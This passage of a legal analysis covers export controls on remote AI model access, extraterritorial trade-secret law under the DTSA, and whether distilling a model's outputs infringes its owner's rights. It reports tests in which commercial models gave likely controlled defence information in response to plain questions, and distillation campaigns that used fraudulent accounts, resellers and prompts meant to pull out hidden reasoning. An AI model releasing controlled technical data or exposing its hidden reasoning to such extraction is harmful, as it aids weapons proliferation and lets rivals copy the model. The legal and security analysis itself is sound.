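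4E091 was still in the regulations on 12 June, as GAO had found a month earlier. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that entry as unavailable on the grounds that BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in 2025, but BIS had not yet done so. Still, Commerce would have looked foolish relying on a rule it had told its own staff not to enforce. 4E091 also would not have helped much with ordinary users, because they never received the weights.

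### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, only the answer leaves the country where the model runs. The government therefore has to show that giving access to a model amounts to sending or releasing it.

BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice on cloud computing and a 2011 opinion support Anthropic's side, because a user who asks Fable 5 a question does not receive the model's technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on BIS's website after the June letter. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item does not necessarily do that, and "theoretical or potential access" is not enough.

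The government's best answer starts with distillation, which Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories use to copy its models' abilities. The government could argue that if technology controls are meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands, access that lets someone copy the capability should count as releasing it. It could add that Congress has long tolerated BIS's broad reading of "export", including the idea of a deemed export, and that the old opinions concerned ordinary computing services, which customers could not learn to replicate just by using them.

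The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. If handing over a program is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why giving someone access to a model through a chat window should be one just because they could distill it.

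The comparison is good but imperfect, because the object-code exclusion applies only inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export of software. For a user in Toronto, the better reply is that Anthropic sent no program of any kind. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, while the June order applied to a foreign user's first question, so the distillation argument would at most justify controlling bulk access. The argument also assumes that a capability is the same as the technology that produces it. The EAR regulate the technology, and the student model's owner still does not know the teacher's weights.

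Sanctions law offers the government little help. Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud-based services, but they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a different statute with different wording. To rely on them, Commerce would have to explain why a definition written for financial sanctions should change the meaning of "release" in the EAR.

### Could the order apply to every foreigner?

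The letter cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It helps the government justify acting urgently, and perhaps helps it argue that a new kind of technology needs a new kind of control. But it does not make an activity an export if it would not otherwise be one.

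The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for particular transactions because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But they regard requiring a licence for every foreign person on the basis of that risk, regardless of country or purpose, as unprecedented.

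The government could defend that step by pointing to the word "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer would use an account in Singapore or Toronto rather than sign up from Beijing under his own name, and Anthropic had just admitted that it could not tell its users' nationalities. If the company cannot tell which customers are dangerous, a control limited to those customers may be useless. This is a serious argument for restricting anonymous accounts. It is a much weaker one for cutting off a Canadian researcher on Anthropic's payroll, whose identity the company knows, and the second letter exempted such employees within two weeks.

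Treating a prompt as an export is the weakest of the government's three steps. Even if Commerce had rewritten the letter to name the weights and narrowed it to a few countries, it would still have had to show that a user who receives an answer has received the model.

### When the answer itself is controlled

One way around that difficulty is to treat the model's answer as the export. A user in Moscow who gets instructions from a model for building a controlled radar component has received information necessary to produce a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers such outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it clearly does, because the definition depends on what the information is for, not on whether a human wrote it.

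The article draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute, which had help from an expert on ITAR, the separate US rules for military items. The institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of defence equipment, without using tricks to get past safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build a way to check whether the answers were right, so the tests show that models can produce restricted kinds of information, but not how useful that information would be.

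On this theory the developer is the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what the system may answer. It could face a civil penalty even when a user tricked the model into answering. Compliance would be very hard because an expert may need hours to decide whether one document contains controlled information, and whether a licence is needed also depends on who reads it. A Canadian in Canada might need no licence for an answer that a South African in Texas could not lawfully receive without one. A developer can't do this analysis for each of millions of conversations, and users may lie about where they are.

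It would be a mistake to read the June letter as an application of this theory.

It named whole models but did not mention particular outputs or identify any controlled item that the models' answers might help someone make. The theory supports blocking certain answers. It supports a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters fail so badly that nothing less would work.

Export control is also a poor tool against distillation. Larkfield's competitor wants several million answers to programming questions, and almost none of them would contain technology on the control list. This might change if the competitor were on the Entity List, since most entries on it also cover technology that is not on the control list. Larkfield would then arguably need a licence to answer even a question about sorting a spreadsheet. No court seems to have considered that argument, and it would help little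 against a competitor that conceals its identity with proxy accounts.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. Its complaint in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* described Fable 5 as integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

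Legion's main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, because using a model remotely is not a release. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from regulation. The second argument looks weaker, because Commerce relied on ECRA, and the EAR contain no such protection.

No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which left little for an injunction to stop. Legion could argue that the government might issue a similar order again, and Kessler's remark about the tools at BIS's disposal would support that argument. But unless a court takes it up, whether access is an export will remain unsettled until the government sends another letter.

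Congress could settle whether export controls cover remote use by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let BIS license remote access and punish violations, as it can for exports, reexports and transfers. The House version describes remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service, to access an item under US jurisdiction. The use of the item must also be capable of posing a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

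If a model is an "item", the House wording seems broad enough to cover a foreigner prompting it. The Senate version, S. 3519, focuses on cloud infrastructure, and the think tank IAPS argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the definition is too narrow. Sponsors of both versions have talked mostly about rented chips. A court applying either text to a chatbot would have to decide how far Congress meant the controls to reach.

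Critics of the June order also cite the bill, arguing that the House would have had no reason to vote to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors wrote in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) that ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access, which leaves open whether it does so implicitly.

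The Remote Access Security Act had still not passed the Senate in mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three she named.

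In the meantime, the November 2026 chip rule may cover a small part of remote use. WilmerHale read it as applying when a data centre abroad serves a permitted customer that provides AI models to a company in a D:5 country. If Larkfield ran its model on a large cluster in Malaysia and sold access to Chinese companies, the chips might need a licence. The rule would not apply if Larkfield served those companies from Oregon, because nobody would have exported the chips.

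### China's draft controls

China's draft rules explicitly distinguish between exporting a model and providing remote access to it. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer would need permission to install such a model on a customer's servers in Jakarta, but not to host it in Shanghai and let the same customer use it over the internet.

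The draft is stricter about weights than American law in December 2026, since BIS no longer lists them. It is more lenient about access than the June letter was, and about as lenient as BIS's older opinions. It also does not restrict distillation, because a foreign rival could query a restricted Chinese model through its API without exporting anything from China as the draft defines export. The controls are not final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance.

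China's draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. American law has a similar exemption, so neither country's controls cover open releases.

### Why open release falls outside the controls

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes material "published" without restrictions on further distribution. Weights that Larkfield posts on those terms are no longer subject to the EAR, so even a company on the Entity List can copy them for any purpose.

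The exclusion exists because controlling what everyone can already read would achieve little, and because requiring a licence to publish would raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

Some developers call a model "open" but attach a licence that limits who may receive it, and the exemption for published weights may not cover such a model. If Larkfield's licence forbade people to pass the weights on to companies in China, the weights would arguably not be published, and the EAR would still apply to them. Larkfield could therefore lose the exemption that let it release the weights without an export licence, because it tried to keep them from an adversary state.

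Letting the public use a model does not publish it either. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have invoked section 734.7 because its software was widely disseminated, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument, that users never receive the model. If they don't, Anthropic has not made it available to them in the relevant sense. As Just Security points out, an answer to one person is not published just because anyone could have asked the question. However, an answer that merely repeats public information may qualify as published.

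BIS wrote the exclusion into its own regulations and could narrow it, subject to the First Amendment, but it has shown no sign of doing so for weights. The Diffusion Rule, the broadest control on models it has issued, did not cover published weights. A new rule could stop American developers from releasing future models, but it could not recall copies that people abroad had already downloaded. In June 2026 the government made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide in a few hours because one company held the weights and obeyed the letter. The government could not do the same with an open model, because no single company controls all the copies.

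## When can a US court hear a trade-secret claim about conduct abroad?

Even if an engineer breaks no export rule by taking Larkfield's weights to China, Larkfield can sue for misappropriation. In a US court, it must show that the DTSA covers what happened abroad and, separately, that the court has jurisdiction over the defendant. Since 2024, courts have read the DTSA so broadly that jurisdiction is now often harder to prove than coverage.

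### The presumption and the two-step test

When courts interpret a federal statute, they presume that it covers only conduct in the United States, but Congress can override this presumption. It keeps judges from applying American law to conduct in another country, and perhaps causing a diplomatic dispute, when Congress never considered the matter.

In *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out the test that courts now use. The European Community had sued an American cigarette company under RICO, a statute against racketeering, accusing it of helping to launder drug money through cigarette sales. Under the test, a court first asks whether the statute clearly and affirmatively indicates that it applies abroad. If it does, the court applies it abroad within whatever limits Congress set. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what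 Congress was mainly trying to regulate or protect, and the plaintiff can proceed only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

Applying this test, the Court held that some of RICO's criminal provisions reach foreign conduct but that private plaintiffs can recover only for injuries suffered in the United States. The justices split four to three on the private claim, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026). The DTSA's private claim, like RICO's, sits alongside criminal provisions, so a defendant in a trade-secret case can argue that only the criminal provisions apply abroad.

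### Section 1837

Those criminal provisions come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made trade-secret theft a federal crime. One of its sections, 18 U.S.C. 1837, *Applicability to conduct outside the United States* (2019), applies the chapter on trade secrets to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under US law, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States." The Department of Justice's *Extraterritoriality* explains that Congress wanted to rebut the presumption against applying US law abroad while making sure that each case had some connection to the country.

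In 2016 Congress put the DTSA's private claim into the same chapter and left section 1837 as it was.

The rule about US offenders gets less attention than the other, but it could matter to Larkfield. If its engineer is an American citizen, the DTSA covers what he does with the weights in Shanghai even if he did nothing wrong before leaving California. His Chinese employer is not a US person, so Larkfield needs a domestic act to bring a DTSA claim against it for conduct abroad.

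### *Motorola v. Hytera*

The leading case on domestic acts involves Motorola and the Chinese company Hytera, which were the main competitors in the world market for two-way radios. According to the Seventh Circuit's 2024 opinion, Hytera was struggling in 2006 to develop digital radios as good as Motorola's. In June 2007 its chief executive approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, and later gave him shares that became worth about $2.5 million. Kok helped Hytera hire two of his colleagues. One of them secretly joined Hytera's payroll while still working for Motorola, and downloaded more than a hundred Motorola documents to answer specific technical questions from Hytera.

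The two colleagues took more than 10,000 technical documents. The stolen files included source code, and Hytera put parts of it directly into its products. Motorola could prove this partly because its programmers' minor mistakes appeared in the same places in Hytera's code. Between 2010 and 2014 Hytera launched radios that worked just like Motorola's. It sold them around the world, including in the United States, and demonstrated them at American trade shows.

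Motorola sued in Illinois in 2017. By the appeal, Hytera admitted the theft and contested only the damages. It argued that the DTSA did not cover its sales outside the United States, because "offense" in section 1837 meant a crime and Motorola's claim was civil. Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) calls this Hytera's strongest argument. The Supreme Court had remarked in 2015 that nobody could find a provision in Title 18 of the US Code, which includes section 1837, where "offense" meant a civil violation.

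The Seventh Circuit answered that section 1837 covers "this chapter", and that Congress kept those words when it added a private claim to the chapter. It added that the 2015 remark came a year before the DTSA, so the DTSA could be the first exception. The first answer is more convincing, because the second assumes that Congress gave an old word a new meaning without amending it. But Motorola might have won even under Hytera's reading, since deliberately stealing trade secrets is a crime as well as a civil wrong.

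The court then had to find an act in the United States in furtherance of the offence. The engineers had downloaded the files in Malaysia, and Hytera had developed its radios abroad. But misappropriation includes using a secret, and the court held that marketing a product that embodies a secret counts as use. Hytera therefore misappropriated Motorola's secrets in the United States each time it promoted the radios at a trade show there. Those acts allowed Motorola to recover for all the harm the offence had caused, wherever Hytera had made the sales.

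The amounts changed twice, as follows (in millions of dollars):

| | Jury | Trial judge | Seventh Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets: compensation | 209.4 | 135.8 | 135.8 |
| Trade secrets: punitive damages | 418.8 | 271.6 | 271.6 |
| Copyright | About 136 | 136.3 | To be recalculated on US sales only |
| Total | 764.6 | 543.7 | 407.4 plus the new copyright figure |

The trial judge reduced the jury's trade-secret figure because it counted both Hytera's profits and the $73.6 million Hytera had saved on research, which compensated Motorola twice for the same gain. The trade-secret award covered sales from 11 May 2016, when the DTSA took effect, to June 2019. *Hyter-ritoriality* (Clifner 2025) cites Hytera's brief, which estimates that at least 80% of the award came from foreign sales.

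Hytera also argued that it had been denied a proper chance to show how much of its profit came from its own work, such as its dealer network. The Seventh Circuit agreed, but held that the mistake made no difference. A DTSA plaintiff is entitled to the larger of two sums: the defendant's profits from the theft, or the plaintiff's own losses plus any further gain to the defendant. Motorola had lost $86.2 million in profits. Adding the $73.6 million Hytera saved on research gave $159.8 million, more than the judge had awarded, and Hytera's own efforts could not reduce that sum. The second measure could be more useful to a developer like Larkfield, because a company that steals a model may save a great deal on research before it sells anything.

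### Why the copyright claim failed abroad

Motorola also had a copyright in its source code, which Hytera had copied, but the Seventh Circuit refused to award copyright damages for any foreign sale.

The Copyright Act does not apply abroad, so Motorola had to rely on an exception called the predicate-act doctrine. This lets a copyright owner recover for foreign infringement if a completed infringement in the United States enabled it or was otherwise directly linked to it. Motorola argued that the engineers had infringed in Illinois by downloading code from a database whose main server was there. But Motorola kept synchronised copies on servers in other countries, including Malaysia, and its own expert admitted there was no evidence of a download from the Illinois server. The court thought it more likely that engineers in Malaysia had used the server there. It expected the copyright award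 to fall to perhaps a tenth of its original size.

The trade shows did not count as copyright infringement, because advertising a product that contains copied code does not itself infringe. Even a log showing a download from Illinois might not have been enough. The Seventh Circuit noted that two other appeals courts had refused to apply the doctrine where the only domestic act was a download from an American server to a computer abroad.

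### The missing causal link

Under the Seventh Circuit's reading of section 1837, Motorola did not have to show that the trade shows had led to any of the foreign sales. In principle, a company could show a few American buyers a product built with stolen trade secrets, sell them nothing, and still owe damages on every unit it sold in Brazil.

*More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) objects that copyright and patent law require a much closer connection to the United States than trade-secret law does. The post calls it odd to give the widest reach to trade secrets, which the owner never publishes and which have no expiry date, because inventors might then prefer secrecy to patents. It also cites a warning in *RJR Nabisco* that a prosecutor can decline a case that would offend a foreign government, but a private plaintiff has no reason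 to.

Clifner illustrates how far the rule might go with an Italian company that copies a Spanish rival's files from a server in France and sells the resulting products across Europe. If the Italian company merely registered for an American trade show, the Spanish company could perhaps recover all its European losses in an American court. Clifner would avoid this by reading "offense" to mean only the improper acquisition of the secret. Motorola would then probably have lost its damages on foreign sales, because Hytera acquired the files in Malaysia.

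The Seventh Circuit replied that section 1837 does not mention causation. The phrase "in furtherance of" comes from conspiracy law, where the act need not itself be illegal. It need only show that the scheme is under way, so an act before the scheme begins or after it is complete does not count. A plaintiff must still prove that the misappropriation caused its damages, but under the DTSA's section on remedies. The court also saw nothing strange in Congress making different choices for different rights. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* calls this part of the opinion "robust" and "laudable" but criticizes the copyright analysis.

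The statute's text seems to support the court. Clifner's reading is hard to accept because even the crime of trade-secret theft includes knowingly receiving or possessing a stolen secret, not just acquiring it. But the facts of *Motorola* made a broad rule easy to adopt. Hytera's trade-show marketing reached customers from around the world, so it may well have contributed to foreign sales. It was also a complete act of misappropriation, so the court did not need to decide whether something less, such as registering for a show, would be enough. A later court could treat that part of the opinion as a passing remark.

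Critics also point to *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), in which the Supreme Court restricted trademark law to infringing uses in American commerce. The defendants had put disputed marks on products abroad, some of which reached the United States. Four justices would have applied the statute to conduct abroad if it was likely to confuse American consumers. The decision suggests that the Court is wary of using American intellectual-property law to police foreign markets. However, the trademark statute fails the first step of the *RJR Nabisco* test, which the DTSA passes. *Abitron* is a greater threat to the Seventh Circuit's fallback ruling that Motorola could recover on foreign sales even if the DTSA did not apply abroad.

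The Supreme Court denied Hytera's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) in February 2025, leaving the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it.

### What other courts have counted as a domestic act

*Motorola* binds only the federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Larkfield would probably sue in California. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says courts there are likely to look to the decision and that at least one already has.

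The most important later ruling is *dmarcian v. DMARC Advisor*, which the Fourth Circuit decided on 10 July 2026. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Dmarcian, Inc. v. DMARC Advisor BV* (2026) describes a North Carolina software company that accused its Dutch business partner of taking its name, code and customers, and of running a nearly identical website. The Dutch company argued that, under *Abitron*, American law did not reach its activities. The court disagreed because section 1837 expressly provides for foreign conduct.

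Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) lists the facts that satisfied the Fourth Circuit. The Dutch company had gained access to secret data on US servers, gone beyond the use its agreement allowed, put the information into competing software, and targeted American customers. It is unclear which of these would have been enough alone. The first is the most interesting for Larkfield because it suggests that taking data from a machine in the United States can be a domestic act even when the person taking it is abroad, though copyright law may not treat the same download as domestic.

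The appeal in *dmarcian* concerned a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial, so the Fourth Circuit did not have to decide whether a small domestic act justifies worldwide damages. The injunction reached well beyond the United States, barring the Dutch company from serving customers outside Europe, Africa and Russia and from changing the disputed source code, according to the opinion on FindLaw. In September, DMARC Advisor asked the Supreme Court to suspend two other orders in the case, one of them for contempt (DMARC Advisor, 2026).

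An Illinois trial court had gone further in May 2025, in *GTY Technology v. Euna Solutions*. A Canadian who worked remotely for a Chicago company had allegedly downloaded its documents in Canada. He argued that he had committed no act in the United States, but he had earlier visited Chicago and discussed the documents with his co-defendant. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the court accepted these talks as an act in furtherance because they were steps towards the theft. This is generous to plaintiffs, because one could equally describe the talks as preparation for an operation that had not begun. The court was also deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so it took the allegations as true.

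Several trial courts had taken a similar approach before *Motorola*. *Questions Linger About DTSA's Scope After Motorola Ruling* (Samplin and Hart, 2024) describes one that counted meetings and contract negotiations in the United States about products containing the secrets as the domestic act. At least two others held that someone other than the defendant can commit that act. In those cases, the defendants had acquired the secrets through an American intermediary or disclosed them to an American web developer. But courts have held that financial harm in the United States does not count, because it results from the offence and does not further it. Larkfield therefore cannot sue over a theft in Singapore merely because it lost money in California.

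### Power over the defendant

A statute can cover a person's conduct even when the court lacks personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that person as a defendant. In *XCoal v. Asanome*, a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the DTSA reached a Japanese citizen's conduct, then considered separately whether it had personal jurisdiction over him. Faegre Drinker's *Courts Continue to Find the Federal Trade Secrets Act Reaches Extraterritorial Conduct* reports that it did. Samplin and Hart warn that the two answers may differ, because a slight contact may qualify as an "act in furtherance" without satisfying constitutional due process.

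A company based elsewhere can be sued in California over its own dealings there only if it deliberately directed its activities at the state, the claim arises from or relates to those activities, and it is fair to make the company defend itself there. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that the plaintiff cannot be the only link between the defendant and the state, so Larkfield's California address is not enough. If the competitor's recruiter wrote to the engineer in California and asked him to bring the weights, the competitor has a contact with the state that is closely related to the claim. If the engineer copied the weights on his own initiative, flew to Shanghai and then offered them for sale, the competitor can argue that it did nothing in California.

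*Contacts with the whole country.* Some foreign companies have dealings in several states but too few in any one state to be sued there. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court add these dealings together if the claim arises under federal law and no state's courts would have jurisdiction. A DTSA claim meets the first condition, but a claim for breach of an employment contract usually does not. Suppose the competitor interviewed the engineer at a conference in Nevada, paid him through a bank in New York and tested the stolen model on rented servers in Virginia. Larkfield could rely on all three contacts. Many courts make this easier for the plaintiff by applying the rule unless the defendant names a state where it could be sued.

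Jurisdiction under Rule 4(k)(2) may be expanding. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not limit federal courts' jurisdiction over foreign defendants in the same way it limits state courts'. But Congress wrote the statute in *Fuld* for particular defendants in terrorism cases. Larkfield could cite *Fuld* to support a broad reading of the rule, and the competitor would answer that Congress has written no such statute for trade secrets.

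A defendant can consent to a court's jurisdiction in a contract, or lose its objection by responding to the suit without raising it. The engineer's employment contract may bind him to litigate in California, but his new employer never signed it. If the competitor had once been Larkfield's joint-venture partner and had signed a confidentiality agreement that named the California courts, Larkfield could hold it to that agreement. A company does not consent by ignoring a lawsuit. The court may enter a default judgment against it, but the company can later attack the judgment by arguing that the court never had jurisdiction.

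A court with jurisdiction may still decline to hear the case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens* if a foreign court would be much more suitable. The competitor would argue that its witnesses and computers are in China. This argument is weaker if the theft took place in California.

### The engineer and the weights

In the simplest version of the departing-employee route, the engineer sits in Larkfield's California office and copies the weights from a server in Oregon. The copying is misappropriation in the United States, even on Clifner's narrow reading of section 1837, so Larkfield can sue him if it can find him. To sue the competitor successfully, Larkfield must also show that the competitor acquired or used the weights when it knew, or had reason to know, that he had taken them improperly.

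The competitor's best chance of escaping the DTSA is to separate its own conduct from the thief's. It would argue that he had completed the theft before it heard of him, and that any offence of its own took place entirely in Shanghai. *Motorola* gives Larkfield some help against this argument, because the Seventh Circuit treated everything that followed from the engineers' original theft as a single offence. But Hytera had directed that theft. A court might hesitate to apply the same reasoning to a company that later received the files from a stranger, although the rulings on American intermediaries suggest that it could.

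Now suppose that Larkfield keeps a second copy of the weights in Dublin, and an Irish engineer copies them there without touching an American server. If the competitor recruited him in Ireland and uses the weights only in China, the DTSA claim fails for lack of a domestic act. Larkfield could try to find one, such as a planning meeting in San Francisco. Clifner fears that a single email passing through the United States could be enough, though none of the rulings described above went that far. Without such an act, Larkfield would have to sue under Irish or Chinese law. If the engineer were an American citizen, the DTSA would reach him, but not his new employer.

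Larkfield's position is much stronger if the competitor sells the product in the United States. Suppose the competitor renames the Dublin copy of the model and offers it to American businesses over the internet. Marketing the model is a use of the secret in the United States, just as Hytera's trade shows were, and Larkfield could seek damages on worldwide sales. The American sales also support personal jurisdiction, at least in the states where the customers are. A foreign theft can therefore stay outside an American court's reach for years, until the thief enters the American market.

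This argument is weaker for know-how. A model built on stolen weights embodies the secret, but a model the competitor trained itself using a method the engineer described may not. The competitor used the method in China, during training, and its American customers receive only the model's answers. Larkfield would argue that the model is the product of the secret and that selling it exploits the secret. The broad definition of use in *Motorola* supports Larkfield, but the radios in that case contained Motorola's code, so the court did not have to consider this argument.

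Larkfield must also say exactly what the method is. Debevoise reports that the Eighth Circuit rejected a claim in *Wilbur-Ellis v. Gompert* because the plaintiff had described only broad categories, such as pricing and business strategy, and could not connect the employees' suspicious departure to a particular secret. "Our approach to training" would probably fail too. Under the DTSA, the owner must also prove that the secrets were not readily ascertainable. In *Comet v. XP Power*, the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had made the defendant prove that they were. If researchers elsewhere have published something close to Larkfield's method, Larkfield may lose on that point before the court considers where the competitor used the method.

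The hardest case for Larkfield is a product that never leaves the adversary state. Suppose the engineer copied the weights in California, and the competitor installs the model only for its own country's interior ministry. The DTSA applies because the copying happened in the United States. But the competitor has no American customers, so jurisdiction over it depends on how it recruited the engineer. If he came to it uninvited, a US court probably can't hear the case against it.

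Damages are uncertain too. Larkfield has lost no sales, since the ministry would never have bought an American model. It could claim the research costs the competitor saved, perhaps $800 million. But the Seventh Circuit allowed such costs only because Hytera's use had harmed Motorola beyond its lost profits. The competitor would argue that the weights are worth as much to Larkfield as before. Larkfield would have to show that a secret is worth less once a rival has it, even if the rival has so far used it for only one customer.

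Suing the ministry itself would be even harder. The main exception to foreign governments' immunity is for commercial activity, and a ministry that sells software fits it better than one that uses software to govern.

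## Does training on a model's outputs violate its owner's rights?

Larkfield's competitor may not need the engineer's files if it can use proxy accounts to distil Larkfield's model. Even if Larkfield then showed that US law reaches the competitor, it could still lose, because training on a model's answers may not infringe any of Larkfield's rights.

### The reported campaigns

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, each a question plus Claude's reply. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad. It said the three had gained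 access through resellers and mainly targeted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning in several steps. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House committee on China. Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as also complaining about networks of unauthorised resellers. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model but did not name a culprit.

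The alleged numbers grew during the year. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to The Standard (2026). That is about 640,000 a day. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That month, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies and put the total at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since late 2024, MeriTalk reports.

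The accused companies have not directly denied distilling American models, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. However, a Moonshot executive said its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to fundamental innovations, not to distillation or copying. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete.

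### Is there a secret in the answers?

A DTSA claim requires a trade secret. The competitor never obtains Larkfield's weights, only answers that Larkfield sends to anyone with an account. So Larkfield would have to argue that the secret is how its model behaves across millions of questions.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that trade-secret law fits distillation better than copyright does. He says access to a leading model is not exactly public, since customers must log in, pay, stay within usage limits and accept terms. In his view, the secret is the behaviour encoded across all those conversations, which a rival can extract only systematically and at scale. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks a trade-secret claim would very probably fail, because even a company with thousands of proxy accounts receives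 the same kind of answer that a legitimate customer could get.

The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife had a database of life-insurance rates, and anyone could get a quote from its website. A rival hired a hacker, whose program collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret even though no single quote was. It reasoned that Compulife had implicitly allowed people to take as many quotes as a human could, but using a bot to take far more might be improper. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the scraping was improper. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Tishler (2026) writes that one could easily see a court applying this reasoning to distillation.

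But the quotes were pieces of a database that already existed, so 43 million of them amounted to a partial copy. Larkfield's model generates each answer on request instead of retrieving it from a store, and the competitor's new weights do not copy anything on Larkfield's servers. Larkfield would have to persuade a court that a tendency to answer well is "information", and then describe it precisely enough to distinguish it from what any good model does.

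Permission is also a problem, because Compulife offered its website to people, whereas AI developers sell a programming interface so that customers' software can send questions in bulk. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) notes that a paying distiller has express permission to query the model. The defendants in *Compulife* had also copied part of the company's copyrighted code, and the court noted in 2024 that they could not have done the scraping without that code.

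Larkfield can reply that it gave the competitor no permission and that the false accounts were improper means. The false accounts also weaken a reverse engineering defence, which traditionally assumes that the defendant obtained the product honestly. However, improper means matter only if the competitor used them to obtain a secret. Someone who buys a published book under a false name, for example, has not stolen a trade secret, because the book's contents are public.

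The competitor could also cite Fedasiuk to argue that Larkfield did not take reasonable measures to protect its secret. He calls the developers' interfaces "embarrassingly porous" and complains that hundreds of fake accounts ran millions of queries.

Sokhansanj is therefore probably right about ordinary answers, but his conclusion is less secure for hidden reasoning, which developers do keep secret. Many American developers let a model work through a problem step by step but hide the steps from customers, because a rival could train on them. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers were getting this reasoning in full, but he wrote in July that there was no evidence that they were.

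Later reports suggest that some distillers were at least trying to obtain hidden reasoning. According to ClawBeat, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges targeted Claude's step-by-step reasoning. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted a feature that users could exploit to obtain all of that reasoning. If Larkfield could show that the competitor had tricked Larkfield's model into revealing hidden reasoning, it would have a much more conventional trade-secret case. It would still need to prove that the reasoning was genuine, because an explanation that a model makes up on request is just another answer. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer.

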